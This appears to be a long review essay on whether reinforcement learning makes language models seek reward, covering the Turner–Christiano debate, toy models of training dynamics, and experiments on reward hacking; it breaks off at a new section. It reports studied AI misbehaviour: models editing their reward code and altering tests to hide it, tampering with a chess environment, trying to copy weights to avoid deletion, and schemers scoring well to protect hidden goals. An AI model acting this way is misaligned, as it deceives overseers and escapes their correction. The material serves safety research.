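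The result depends on how the network is built. Suppose m is the output of a logistic gate that is almost shut. The gradient on the gate's own parameter is then multiplied by m(1 − m), so when m is 0.0001, the gradient falls from about 1 to about 0.0001. The result also depends on the model having a circuit that represents the grader, since without one there is nothing to connect.

Commenters on Turner's essay argued about a similar case. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number and considers whether trying to increase it would be a good idea. Dai suggested that even if the agent answers "bad", a slight modification that made it answer "good" would raise its expected reward, so training should move in that direction. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, replied that there is no gradient towards answering "good"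 if the agent never explores that answer. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, disagreed, arguing that if some parameter determines how much the agent maximises reward, the gradient will obviously increase that parameter.

Pope and Gray may have had different networks in mind. If the agent samples its answer and never samples "good", it can't be rewarded for that answer. If concern for reward varies by degree inside the network, like m, there can be a gradient from the start. Oliver Sourbut, trying to reconcile the two, noted that RL can't reinforce an untried action except as a side effect of generalisation. That exception is large in a language model, because every update changes weights that the model uses for all its outputs.

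### Wanting what one can't observe

Ringer's step from not seeing reward to not wanting it doesn't follow, because people want things they will never observe. A novelist can want readers a century from now and choose a publisher with that in mind. This requires only a concept of the thing and some beliefs about what leads to it.

A pretrained language model already knows about graders, and thinking about the test script can help it pass. Turner's 2022 argument therefore fits it less well than it fits an agent that starts with random weights. Turner imagined someone asking why an agent wouldn't start thinking early in training that putting trash away leads to reward, and replied by asking why, in a blue room, the agent wouldn't start thinking that putting trash away leads to the wall being blue. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that starts with random weights, since it has no concept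 of reward or of blue walls. But a pretrained model has a concept of reward, and thoughts about the wall can't help it pass as thoughts about the test script can.

Turner's essay mentioned that starting from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in ways Turner hadn't analysed. In 2025, Turner conceded that pretraining makes thoughts about reward possible early in RL and that RLHF may well reinforce them, but added that the question still depends on evidence.

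### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made the most direct objection in the comments. Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one like "try to complete the task", so gradient descent should select the first policy over time. In the toy model, the gradient of expected reward with respect to m is the grader circuit's pass rate minus the repair circuit's. In these terms, Christiano claims that the difference will usually be positive for a capable model.

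Turner answered that a reason why something should happen doesn't explain how it happens. Suppose an agent learns to turn right when a maze's exit is on the right, but not when a wall is in the way. To do this, it has to represent exits and walls, so training builds those features, but it doesn't have to represent the memory location that stores its reward.

Christiano had anticipated this kind of objection and compared it with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He asked how GPT-3 got from statistical associations between words to thinking about what they mean, if gradient descent can't find ways of thinking that a network doesn't already use. Turner replied that supervised learning, unlike RL, gives an exact gradient towards the desired output.

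This reply has some merit, because RL can only reweight what the model samples. But this limit supports Turner's argument less for a language model, because the model has already learned the concept of a grader in pretraining.

Turner also treats people as evidence that RL can produce agents that mainly want things other than reward. Christiano thinks this evidence is weak, because human brains seem to do a lot besides searching for a policy with high reward. On evolution, he thinks people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it.

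### How often reward and task come apart

Christiano and Turner's disagreement depends partly on how often the grader rewards something other than the task. Christiano argued that incomplete exploration could plausibly teach an agent to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as an RL system, replied that the order of events matters. In an agent's first few examples, doing the task and getting reward may go together, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task, and then becomes smart enough to understand its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

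Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task differ only in rare, extreme situations, such as when the AI could seize control of its reward. Finnveden argued that it is less plausible if small differences are everywhere, as in RLHF, where a model can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer the human will rate most highly. Byrnes agreed that this would favour reward-seeking if other things were equal. They might not be, because regularization, which penalises some solutions during training, could favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

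In coding tasks, anticipating the grader would help with the Qwen Team's test that required a typo. On most bugs, though, a real fix also passes, so reasoning about the grader may help little or even hurt.

Turner's essay gives another reason training might produce reward-seeking. If training covers many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own specialised skills, but all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward. Turner adds that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

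### Protecting a goal from training

Turner gives another reason to doubt that reward-seeking would take over. An intelligent agent that cares about putting trash away wouldn't press the reward button, because it would foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button instead and put away less trash. Turner approved a similar story about a model trained on human approval. The model first learns to be honest and nice, later realises that it could earn approval by tricking people, and avoids such tricks so that training can't reinforce them. Daniel Filan doubted the story, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce a tendency to try new things in case they turn out to be good. That tendency could lead the model into subtle manipulation even if it likes people.

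Even if the agent protects its goal, the outcome may not be safe. Pope pointed out that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent updates it didn't endorse. Pope classed this as seeking power rather than reward. A language model in training has no such button, but it could protect its goal by scoring well. With GRPO and no KL penalty, a prompt on which every rollout passes produces no update, so a model that always passed would keep whatever goal it had. If it passed in order to keep that goal, it would be an instrumental reward-seeker.

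Chris van Merwijk, one of Evan Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, said in the comments that the paper's account of deception already centered on the idea that RL reinforces existing computations. In that account, a model behaves well because it understands how training works, and training then reinforces the model, including its hidden goal. This argument for the danger of deception relies on the same fact that Turner uses to argue against a different danger.

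### Critics and planners

Some RL systems use reward as a prediction target as well as a weight. In some implementations of PPO, the value network (or *critic*) and the policy share most of their layers, so learning to predict reward also changes layers that the policy uses to act. This could make information about reward readily available to the policy, though the policy wouldn't necessarily act on it.

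Planning is a more serious problem for the argument. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully run, chooses actions by calculating how much reward they will bring. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximizer but doesn't believe any real training process tends towards it.

AlphaZero, which plays board games, is harder to classify. It searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a learned value function. Turner holds that the system as a whole doesn't optimise reward, because it relies so much on learned scores. The opposing view is that a long enough search would reach the ends of games, where the actual results correct any errors in those scores. Turner has suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search while the agent acts.

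The commenter jacob_cannell challenged Turner on a related example. An agent trained to fetch raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, faces a maze containing a blueberry that would earn 100. Turner argued that an agent that understood its training could refuse to explore the maze because it foresaw that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker. jacob_cannell replied that an agent that can predict how reward will change it can also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. As evidence, jacob_cannell cited EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of its environment, and expected it to go for the blueberry. Turner countered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew the brain had reward circuitry.

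The distinction between planners and model-free learners is less clear for language models. GRPO is model-free, but the policy it trains can plan in its written reasoning. When Qwen-Turbo chose a patch by reasoning about its grader, it was planning, on a small scale, to get a passing grade. Restricting the argument to model-free algorithms therefore doesn't exclude planning by the models they train.

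### Supervised learners can have goals too

Someone might use the equivalences to avoid these objections. They would argue that RL on a language model is just supervised learning on the model's own outputs, and that supervised learning only teaches a model to reproduce patterns, so RL can only teach habits.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about supervised learning, because a model can become goal-directed by learning goal-directed patterns in its data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that training on human writing plausibly leads models to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. They think RLHF makes this worse because it rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluator. They propose training a predictor that is indifferent to the effects of its predictions. Their design prevents a deployed model's outputs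 from feeding back into its training.

Supervised learning can also make a model respond to reward specifically. For example, training on Anthropic's documents about a reward-maximizing Claude could do this without any RL. Policies that take a desired reward as input are another example. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says these policies have advantages, because developers can ask for a moderate reward instead of as much as possible. But it warns that a careless user could ask for a reward far higher than any in the model's training data.

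If the appeal to supervised learning worked, it would also rule out skills that RL does produce. The update formula has no term for bugs, just as it has no term for a desire for reward, but RL still makes models better at finding and fixing bugs. What a model learns depends on its outputs, its existing circuits and how updates generalise, and the formula specifies none of these.

### Human data and selected data

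Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to imitate people, which is a form of supervised learning, would probably not cause human extinction even if it were very advanced. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so it would be unlikely to do either.

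This argument depends on people having produced the data, as the reply to one objection shows. David Krueger had suggested that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and go to inhuman lengths. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain its whole dataset, and a rule to act like a human in most contexts but optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. They acknowledge that this answer would fail if the dataset contained only optimal actions, but they don't see how anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

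Data selected by reward come closer to that exception. A test script selects the passing patches, so nobody has to recognise the best possible patch. The accepted patches are far from optimal in Cohen and Hutter's sense, which includes taking over the world to make sure of success. But "write whatever passes" fits every accepted sample, while "write what a programmer would write" may fit less and less well, because the model writes the samples and the grader rejects the failures, including the ones that look most human.

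Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to RL. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They also criticise people who draw conclusions about imitators from examples that involve only RL agents. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about RL agents from an argument about imitators. Cohen and Hutter's argument may not even cover ordinary SFT, because strong models now write most of the training responses.

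Using a KL penalty to hold an RL model close to a purely predictive model doesn't reliably keep it safe either, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The earlier result on conditioning gives some idea of why, since a KL divergence of 4.6 is enough to raise the chance of a bad kind of output from 1% to 100%.

### The opposite lesson

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and four co-authors consider how to keep a language model a pure predictor, which forecasts text without pursuing goals of its own. They think supervised fine-tuning is mostly fine if the new data resemble the pretraining data. But they regard fine-tuning on trajectories selected for high reward as "essentially the same" as doing the RL update directly, with the same risk that the model stops being a predictor.

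They worry about such data for two reasons. First, text selected for reward isn't a representative record of anything, unlike pretraining text, which records the world as people happened to write about it. Second, if the model wrote the text, training on it makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, perhaps including its own future outputs.

The same rewards can also be consistent with several different lessons. Suppose raters reward images for their beauty. The model might learn to depict a more beautiful world, to depict whatever these raters find beautiful, or to imitate a flatterer who wants their approval. All three could earn the same reward. If the developers replaced RL with SFT on the top-rated images, the data would still fit all three.

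"Essentially the same" is too strong a description of whole training runs, because RFT and policy gradients match only on the first step. But we can't use their later differences to determine whether a model trained on passing patches has learned to fix bugs or to satisfy the grader. Nor can we use the equivalence alone to decide whether RL is as safe as imitation or selective imitation is as risky as RL, since that requires evidence about at least one of them.

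Turner and Ringer's argument refutes the inference from "we trained it on reward" to "it wants reward". Training can raise a model's average reward for thousands of steps without the model ever acting on a belief about its grader, as happened with the coin-collecting agent. But if a model already knows about graders and sometimes reasons about them, the same update rule can strengthen that reasoning whenever it helps the model pass.

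## How reweighting can favour reward-seeking

If a model sometimes reasons about its grader, training can reinforce that reasoning. How common it becomes depends on how much more reward it brings than the alternatives, and for how long.

### The odds of reasoning about reward

Suppose the coding model reasons about what earns reward, and acts on its conclusions, in a share q of its rollouts. These rollouts earn s_R on average. The others earn s_L, where L stands for "local" because they rely on skills specific to the task. One exact round of reward-weighted regression changes the share to

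q′ = q s_R / [q s_R + (1 − q) s_L].

Dividing q′ by 1 − q′ gives the new odds:

q′/(1 − q′) = (s_R/s_L) × q/(1 − q).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by s_R/s_L. If q = 0.001, s_R = 0.6 and s_L = 0.4, the odds start at 1 to 999 and grow by half every round, so reward-seeking passes 50% of rollouts after 18 rounds. Starting from one rollout in a million, it would take 35 rounds, so a starting share a thousand times smaller only about doubles the number of rounds.

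This assumes that training changes how often the model reasons about reward but not how well either approach works. On a single bug with a consistent test script, the assumption fails after one exact round, which removes every failure. Both approaches then have an average reward of 1, and the share of outputs that reason about reward stays at 0.15%. The odds of such reasoning keep growing only if each round brings new bugs on which reasoning about the grader still helps.

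Usually the model also gets better at the task itself. The table gives the share of reward-seeking rollouts when s_L stays at 0.4, and when it rises by 0.04 per round to 0.6 or 0.8. s_R stays at 0.6 in all three cases.

| Rounds | s_L stays at 0.4 | s_L rises to 0.6 | s_L rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.75% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.32% | 0.17% |
| 18 | 60% | 0.32% | 0.02% |

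Once local skill catches up, reward-seeking stops spreading, and if local skill pulls ahead, training removes it.

s_R may not be the larger number. In the Qwen Team's review, rollouts that reasoned about the grader passed slightly less often than the others, and with those pass rates each round would lower the odds of such reasoning by about 7%. But GRPO compares rollouts on the same bug. If the model reasons about its grader mostly on hard bugs, the reasoning could help on every one of them even though rollouts that contain it pass less often overall.

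The formula also assumes that the batch contains some reward-seeking rollouts. If they make up one in a million rollouts, the chance of sampling even one in 18 rounds of 512 rollouts is 0.9%. If none is sampled, training can change their share only through weights that reward-seeking reasoning has in common with other behavior.

### Gradient steps and rare behavior

Policy gradients treat rare behavior less generously than exact reweighting does. Suppose one parameter sets the log-odds of reward-seeking. The derivative of expected reward with respect to it is

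q(1 − q)(s_R − s_L),

which is 0.0002 at the start of the example. A gradient step of size 1 therefore raises the odds by 0.02%, where a round of reweighting raised them by 50%. If the skills stayed fixed, reward-seeking would need about 5,000 steps to reach half the rollouts, and about 5 million if it started at one in a million.

Meanwhile, 999 rollouts in every 1,000 train the local skill. If s_L has its own log-odds parameter, the derivative with respect to that parameter is (1 − q) s_L (1 − s_L), or about 0.24. s_L rises from 0.4 to above 0.6 in four steps, before the share of reward-seeking changes noticeably.

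A head start of this kind lasts only if the local skill can go on improving. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, includes a case where the skill reaches a limit. Faithful attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, while a hack always earns 1. Suppose the model fails in 90% of rollouts, makes a faithful attempt of this kind in 9% and hacks in 1%. The gradient raises the logit of the faithful approach seven times as fast as that of the hack. Later, when failures have disappeared and 99% of rollouts are faithful, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful attempts are now slightly below average, so their logit falls and the hack's rises.

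In this model, exact gradient ascent always ends at the hack, no matter how long the faithful approach dominates first. Geodesic also simulated training on small batches. Some runs sampled the hack early by chance and learned it, even though exact gradients would have kept them faithful for the whole simulated period.

### Many training environments

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a mathematical counterpart to Turner's suggestion that varied tasks could all reinforce thoughts about reward. It models training on many environments at once, where an environment is a kind of task together with its grader. In the model, two skills can improve to the same maximum, and each improves only on the rollouts that use it. The post calls the speed at which a skill improves its *learnability*.

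In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts with the higher skill and the local skill improves slowly, or if the two skills start equal and its own improves much faster. Dominating is hard in either case if reward-seeking starts with a small share. With q = 0.001 and starting skills of 0.6 for reward-seeking and 0.4 for the local skill, the local skill would have to improve about 3,000 times more slowly than in the gradient example above.

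Transfer between environments can make up for this. If the model reasons about its grader in a coding task and passes, the update may also make it more likely to reason about graders in a mathematics task. If there are N similar environments and each update carries over to every other one at a fraction c of its strength, learning speeds up by a factor of 1 + c(N − 1).

Suppose the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully across N environments, but skill at either approach doesn't transfer at all. The tendency then grows N times as fast as it would in one environment, while skill in each environment improves no faster than before. In the running example, reward-seeking comes to dominate when there are more than about 3,000 environments. If only one rollout in 10,000 is reward-seeking at the start, the threshold is about 30,000. Both thresholds would be lower if skill at reward-seeking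 transferred at all.

The post calls this threshold the *critical diversity*. On logarithmic axes, its plot of critical diversity against the starting share is close to a straight line. Reward-seeking can therefore be very rare at first and still win in the model, provided that training is diverse enough. (The equations track average updates, so they leave out the chance that no reward-seeking rollout ever appears.)

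In further simulations, the environments had different starting skills and learnabilities, and transfer was weaker between less similar environments. The relationship held for three ways of arranging up to 10,000 environments. The code rescaled the distances between environments to keep the thresholds in a convenient range, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how many environments a real developer would need.

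### What drives the result

This result depends mainly on the assumptions that reasoning about reward earns more on average at the start and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument, describing tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well in many environments. The upward trend in their RL run fits the model, but we can't tell from a single run what effect more environments would have had.

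In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen gives a reason to expect reward-seeking to be easy to learn. A model that wants to score well mostly needs to learn what the grader rewards, and can then work out how to produce it, whereas a model that acts from habit needs the habit itself to change. A commenter on *Physics of RL* thought that reasoning about reward might also help a model discover better strategies, but found it quite plausible that narrower drives would make the best strategies easier to find.

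The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at the task doesn't improve the reward-seeking rollouts. In practice, a model that has learned to repair date-handling code can also use that skill to satisfy a grader, so allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Another commenter argued that the same overlap could work against reward-seeking. If reward-seeking relies on the local skill in every environment, the extra reasoning adds length without improving the result, so training should favour skipping it. The toy model doesn't penalise this extra length, although developers often penalise long outputs.

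Sorting rollouts into two kinds is also artificial. The coding model might find a fault by ordinary debugging and think about the grader only when it chooses an error message. A third commenter pointed out that "reward-seeking" combines planning ahead with treating the grading process as something the model can influence, and that a model can do one without the other. For instance, a health assistant whose reward depends on heart rate and steps taken might carefully plan to force its user to exercise without ever considering its reward signal. The author replied that the intended contrast was between merely taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to optimise for it. By that standard, the health assistant isn't a reward-seeker, even if it is dangerous.

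The author regards the model as a source of hypotheses and asks for experiments. The author thinks existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult to analyse because nobody could isolate the individual assumptions. Researchers could instead build small test cases from language models, choosing environments where reasoning about reward gives a measured advantage and using supervised fine-tuning to make that reasoning common enough to appear in a small RL run. Training on one environment at a time would show whether reasoning about reward grows faster when its advantage is larger, and whether it transfers better than local skills. Training on many environments would show whether diversity lowers the starting share that reward-seeking needs.

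### Ordinary strategies transfer too

As another commenter observed, arithmetic generalises across many tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Reward-seeking therefore competes with general problem-solving methods as well as narrow habits.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive a formula for this kind of transfer. Their simplified model first picks a reasoning strategy for the prompt and then writes an answer. Training multiplies a strategy's probability on each training prompt by some factor. On a new prompt, the strategy's probability is proportional to its original value times all these factors, each raised to a power that measures how much that training prompt overlaps with the new one.

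Suppose training doubles the odds that the model studies the test script on each of 100 training prompts, and a new prompt has an overlap of 0.05 with each. One training prompt alone would raise the odds on the new prompt by only 3.5%, but all 100 together would multiply them by 2⁵, or 32. The derivation assumes that the features describing the prompts stay fixed and that the features of different training prompts don't overlap.

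Cheng and colleagues also derive the result of long training with a very small KL penalty. On a new prompt, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support. A strategy's support is the number of training prompts on which it can work, weighted by their overlap with the new prompt. If the new prompt overlaps equally with ten environments, a method that works in all ten displaces a trick that works in one. Reasoning about the grader might work in all ten, but so might reproducing an error before editing the code. If both do, the small KL penalty preserves their original proportions, as it did for equally rewarded patches. Without a penalty, the method that was initially more common takes over, which would usually be ordinary debugging.

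So broad applicability gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks, but not over broad skills. To outcompete broad skills, it has to succeed where they fail, as it could on the Qwen Team's test that required a typo.

The paper's experiments cover ordinary strategies. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared its methods with the original model's on 240 questions, using 16 answers from each model per question. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search every time. In 12.7% of the trained model's answers, the method didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. These methods could be new, or they could just have been rare in the original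 model.

Transfer in these experiments was much less regular than in the toy models. Training on the same mathematics problems moved the Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The number of environments alone may therefore predict little.

### Motives that earn the same reward

Some motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so they earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris analyse this case in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They break a model down into *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions, and draw a causal graph to predict which patterns gain influence.

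For a coding agent, the graph begins with the agent's actions. These affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives, which together determine the reward. The reward affects how much influence the pattern behind the actions will have on the deployed model, and that influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To predict how strongly training favours a pattern, one works out which actions it would produce and follows the arrows from those actions to the pattern's future influence.

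Three kinds of motive can do equally well on this graph:

- A reward-seeker aims at reward, which is a cause of influence. It is the best-known member of Mallen's wider class of fitness-seekers.
- A schemer aims at something that influence would help it achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower drives that together earn maximum reward, such as wanting to pass correct tests, wanting to pass faulty ones and wanting to impress the reward model.

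A model that wants only what its developers intended scores slightly lower if the grader is flawed, because it passes up the reward for passing faulty tests. Whether training favours other motives can depend on what the model is able to do. For example, a model might want a high number in the log file where the training program records rewards. Training favours this motive if the model can get a high number only by passing the tests. But if the model can edit the log without changing the reward used for training, it may do that instead, and training won't increase the motive's influence.

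*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of fixed policies and lets RL change only their weights. It proves that under gradient ascent every policy with less than the highest average reward disappears. Among policies that share the highest reward, the more common one increases its lead, as happened with equally correct answers. If a reward-seeker and a bug-fixer always passed the same tests, training would therefore increase the lead of whichever started with more weight.

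They also built a model that behaves roughly like such a mixture. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to play two characters on multiple-choice questions, with each question labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The fine-tuned model played each character about half the time. They then ran RL on only the A questions, rewarding correct answers. After that, the model played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label.

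RL had selected a whole character, including its refusals, even though the model never refused the training prompts when it was playing Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models and with characters that reasoned in different languages. But they had built the two characters into the models themselves. The experiment shows that RL can work by selecting among existing policies, but it doesn't show whether ordinary models contain a reward-seeker and a bug-fixer that are this distinct.

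Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. In its example, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of cognition complete training tasks equally often, but only the aligned one completes tasks outside training. Three simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two. They performed indistinguishably during training, but only the run that started with mostly aligned cognition did well outside training.

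### Priors and the order of learning

If reward doesn't settle which motive develops, other factors must. Mallen and Shlegeris call these *implicit priors*, a catch-all term for everything apart from reward that makes a pattern more or less likely. They compare the result to a Bayesian posterior, which depends on both a motive's prior plausibility and its fit to training. The table above gives an example of a strong prior, with reward-seeking still in only 5.5% of rollouts after ten rounds at a 50% advantage.

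Pretraining supplies much of the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish RL without learning hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried those hacks. Speed may favour narrow drives, since a model acting on habit doesn't have to work out what its grader will reward. Simplicity may favour a general motive, because one goal that covers every task could take fewer parameters than a long list of drives.

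Training in new environments can favour reward-seeking over a kludge of drives. If the model has no drive suited to a task but can tell what would score well, and acts on that knowledge, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorising it. A commenter replied that language models do memorise some passages word for word, and that larger ones seem to memorise a greater share of their training text.

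The pressure towards reward-seeking depends on how varied the incentives are. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a separate drive for each might be enough to earn high reward. Even ten thousand coding problems could provide very little diversity if the same kind of test script grades them all.

Many possible long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, so a simple count of goals favours schemers over reward-seekers. Another commenter objected that such a count proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. A thousand goals with a prior of one in a million each have a combined prior of 0.1%, less than a single goal with a prior of 1%. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, adds that a schemer needs to reason that reward is only a means and that it should stop pursuing reward when something else works better. If that reasoning never changes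 what the model does in training, it may fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

The order of events in training can also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that tries a crude hack early, gets caught a few times and learns to avoid the hack. It may then never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward than honest work. A graph of a single episode can't represent this, because each update depends on what the model has already learned. They concede that if motives form mainly in this way, their framework won't help much in predicting them.

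Developers further complicate the graph by testing models before release and retraining the ones that misbehave, so reward isn't the only cause of influence. A strict reward-seeker could earn the highest possible reward in training and still fail one of Mallen's honest tests, whereas a schemer has a reason to pass it.

### Motives that change after training

In a comment, Oliver Habryka objected that Mallen and Shlegeris's post leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. In a follow-up in May 2026, Mallen agreed that this was the most important omission and wrote that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen compared it to human culture, which explains much of what people want that natural selection doesn't. Mallen expects such processes to matter more as models become more stable, because present models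 lose coherence in very long contexts and their errors tend to accumulate.

Reward-seeking may be especially unlikely to survive deployment. A deployed model will meet many situations in which it is unclear what "reward" would refer to. A model that wants a high score on its current task also has little reason to preserve that desire, whereas a model with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to protect that goal. Redwood Research therefore considers it somewhat likely that long-term goals would replace reward-seeking. In its later analysis, a single copy of a model might start this change by adopting an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and passing the goal to other copies through shared memory.

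## Experiments with supervised training on selected outputs

Since 2024, several groups have tested whether a model fine-tuned only on text that scored well starts to game graders on quite different tasks. If it does, supervised updates can teach more than the particular trick in that text. Some groups used the model's own samples, and others used text from another model.

### Expert iteration

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions whose graders rewarded the wrong thing, such as agreeing with the user's opinion. The model could reason in a scratchpad that was hidden from the graders. In each of 15 rounds, it answered each of 400 questions five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each question.

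Four other sets of questions tested for different hacks. In one, the model chose between a correct function and a list of special cases written to satisfy a faulty test. In another, it sorted someone's email and could hide a message accusing it of misconduct. Averaged over the four sets, the model hacked 2.6 times as often after training as before. The increase was 19 percentage points for the coding task but only 1 point for the email task. After training, the scratchpads also contained more reasoning about how someone would evaluate the answer, and this kind of reasoning could transfer between environments.

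A simpler experiment in the same study shows the effect of selection more clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered opinion questions without a scratchpad. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered answers. The copy trained on agreeing answers scored higher with the flawed graders on every dataset except the email task and the choice between functions. The unfiltered copy is an important control because even training on helpful, honest answers usually increased hacking in the study's other experiments.

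The agreeable answers contained no reasoning about graders, so the model may have learned to tell people what they want to hear. That would explain much of the transfer even if the model had no belief about what earns reward. The tasks were also easy to hack, and hacking earned reward on at least half of the training questions, far more than in normal training.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, used both expert iteration and PPO to train an Anthropic model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 45 in 32,768, about half of all batches of 512 rollouts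 would contain at least one such edit, which further training could reinforce.

### Demonstrations of harmless hacks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to game graders from demonstrations that another model wrote. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, contains 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks. In each, the user asks for something and explains how they will score it, for example by whether an email includes polite phrases. The assistant then writes a poor answer that scores well. GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a judge model removed any that were harmful or dishonest.

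The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these dialogues, and trained control models on answers that didn't game the score. The models trained on hacks gamed new scoring rules more often than the controls. When they could choose who would grade their work, they preferred graders who knew less about the subject. When asked to write their own reward functions, they often wrote functions that always gave the maximum score. In a chess game that ran on a computer the model could tamper with, the fine-tuned model tried to hack 94% of the time, although its training included no chess or file tampering.

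A reader pointed out that the dialogues fit two rules equally well. The model could be doing whatever scores well, or doing whatever the scoring rule mentions. A scoring rule that penalizes a phrase would distinguish the two, since a model that cares about its score should then avoid the phrase. The researchers agreed that the data were ambiguous. They reported that the fine-tuned models were less good at avoiding behavior the reward model would penalize, and on some questions were worse at it than the original model.

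This suggests that the models had partly learned a habit of including whatever the scoring rule mentioned. But that habit can't explain why they chose ignorant graders or rewrote reward functions. Those behaviors could come from a broader idea of what cheating involves, or from some tendency to seek reward alongside the cruder habit.

GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to scores. It sometimes fantasized about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband or tried to copy its weights to avoid deletion. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in unrelated settings. It was less common here than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice, and it didn't appear when the training data contained only the coding tasks.

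*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* covers more serious hacks. It introduces 8,993 model-written scenarios that explain how the grader calculates reward and make clear that the hack is forbidden. In one, an AI controls a drone that surveys a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for each hot spot it finds. It can earn more by starting a fire with its welding torch, then deleting the torch from the flight log. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to hack in scenarios with minor harm raised its hack success rate in scenarios with serious harm from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on scenarios without oversight raised its success rate on hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%.

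Many scenarios have a control version in which hacking brings no benefit. A model that hacks only when it expects to gain should behave well in the control version, whereas a model that has simply learned to misbehave should hack in both. However, human reviewers found that only 64% of the control versions worked as intended, compared with 88% of the hackable scenarios, and the main results come from the hackable ones. The increases could therefore mean that the model became more willing to break rules, largely regardless of reward. The scenarios also share a structure, so the transfer is more between levels of harm than between kinds of task.

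How far a hack generalises also depends on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 ways to exploit a code checker and testing them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, so only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to use new exploits unasked. EleutherAI suspects this is related to its earlier failure to get Qwen models to hack through RL. Those models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to.

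### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In all these experiments, the training answers gamed a grader. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, removed every answer that did so and still increased hacking. (This is the Turner who wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.)

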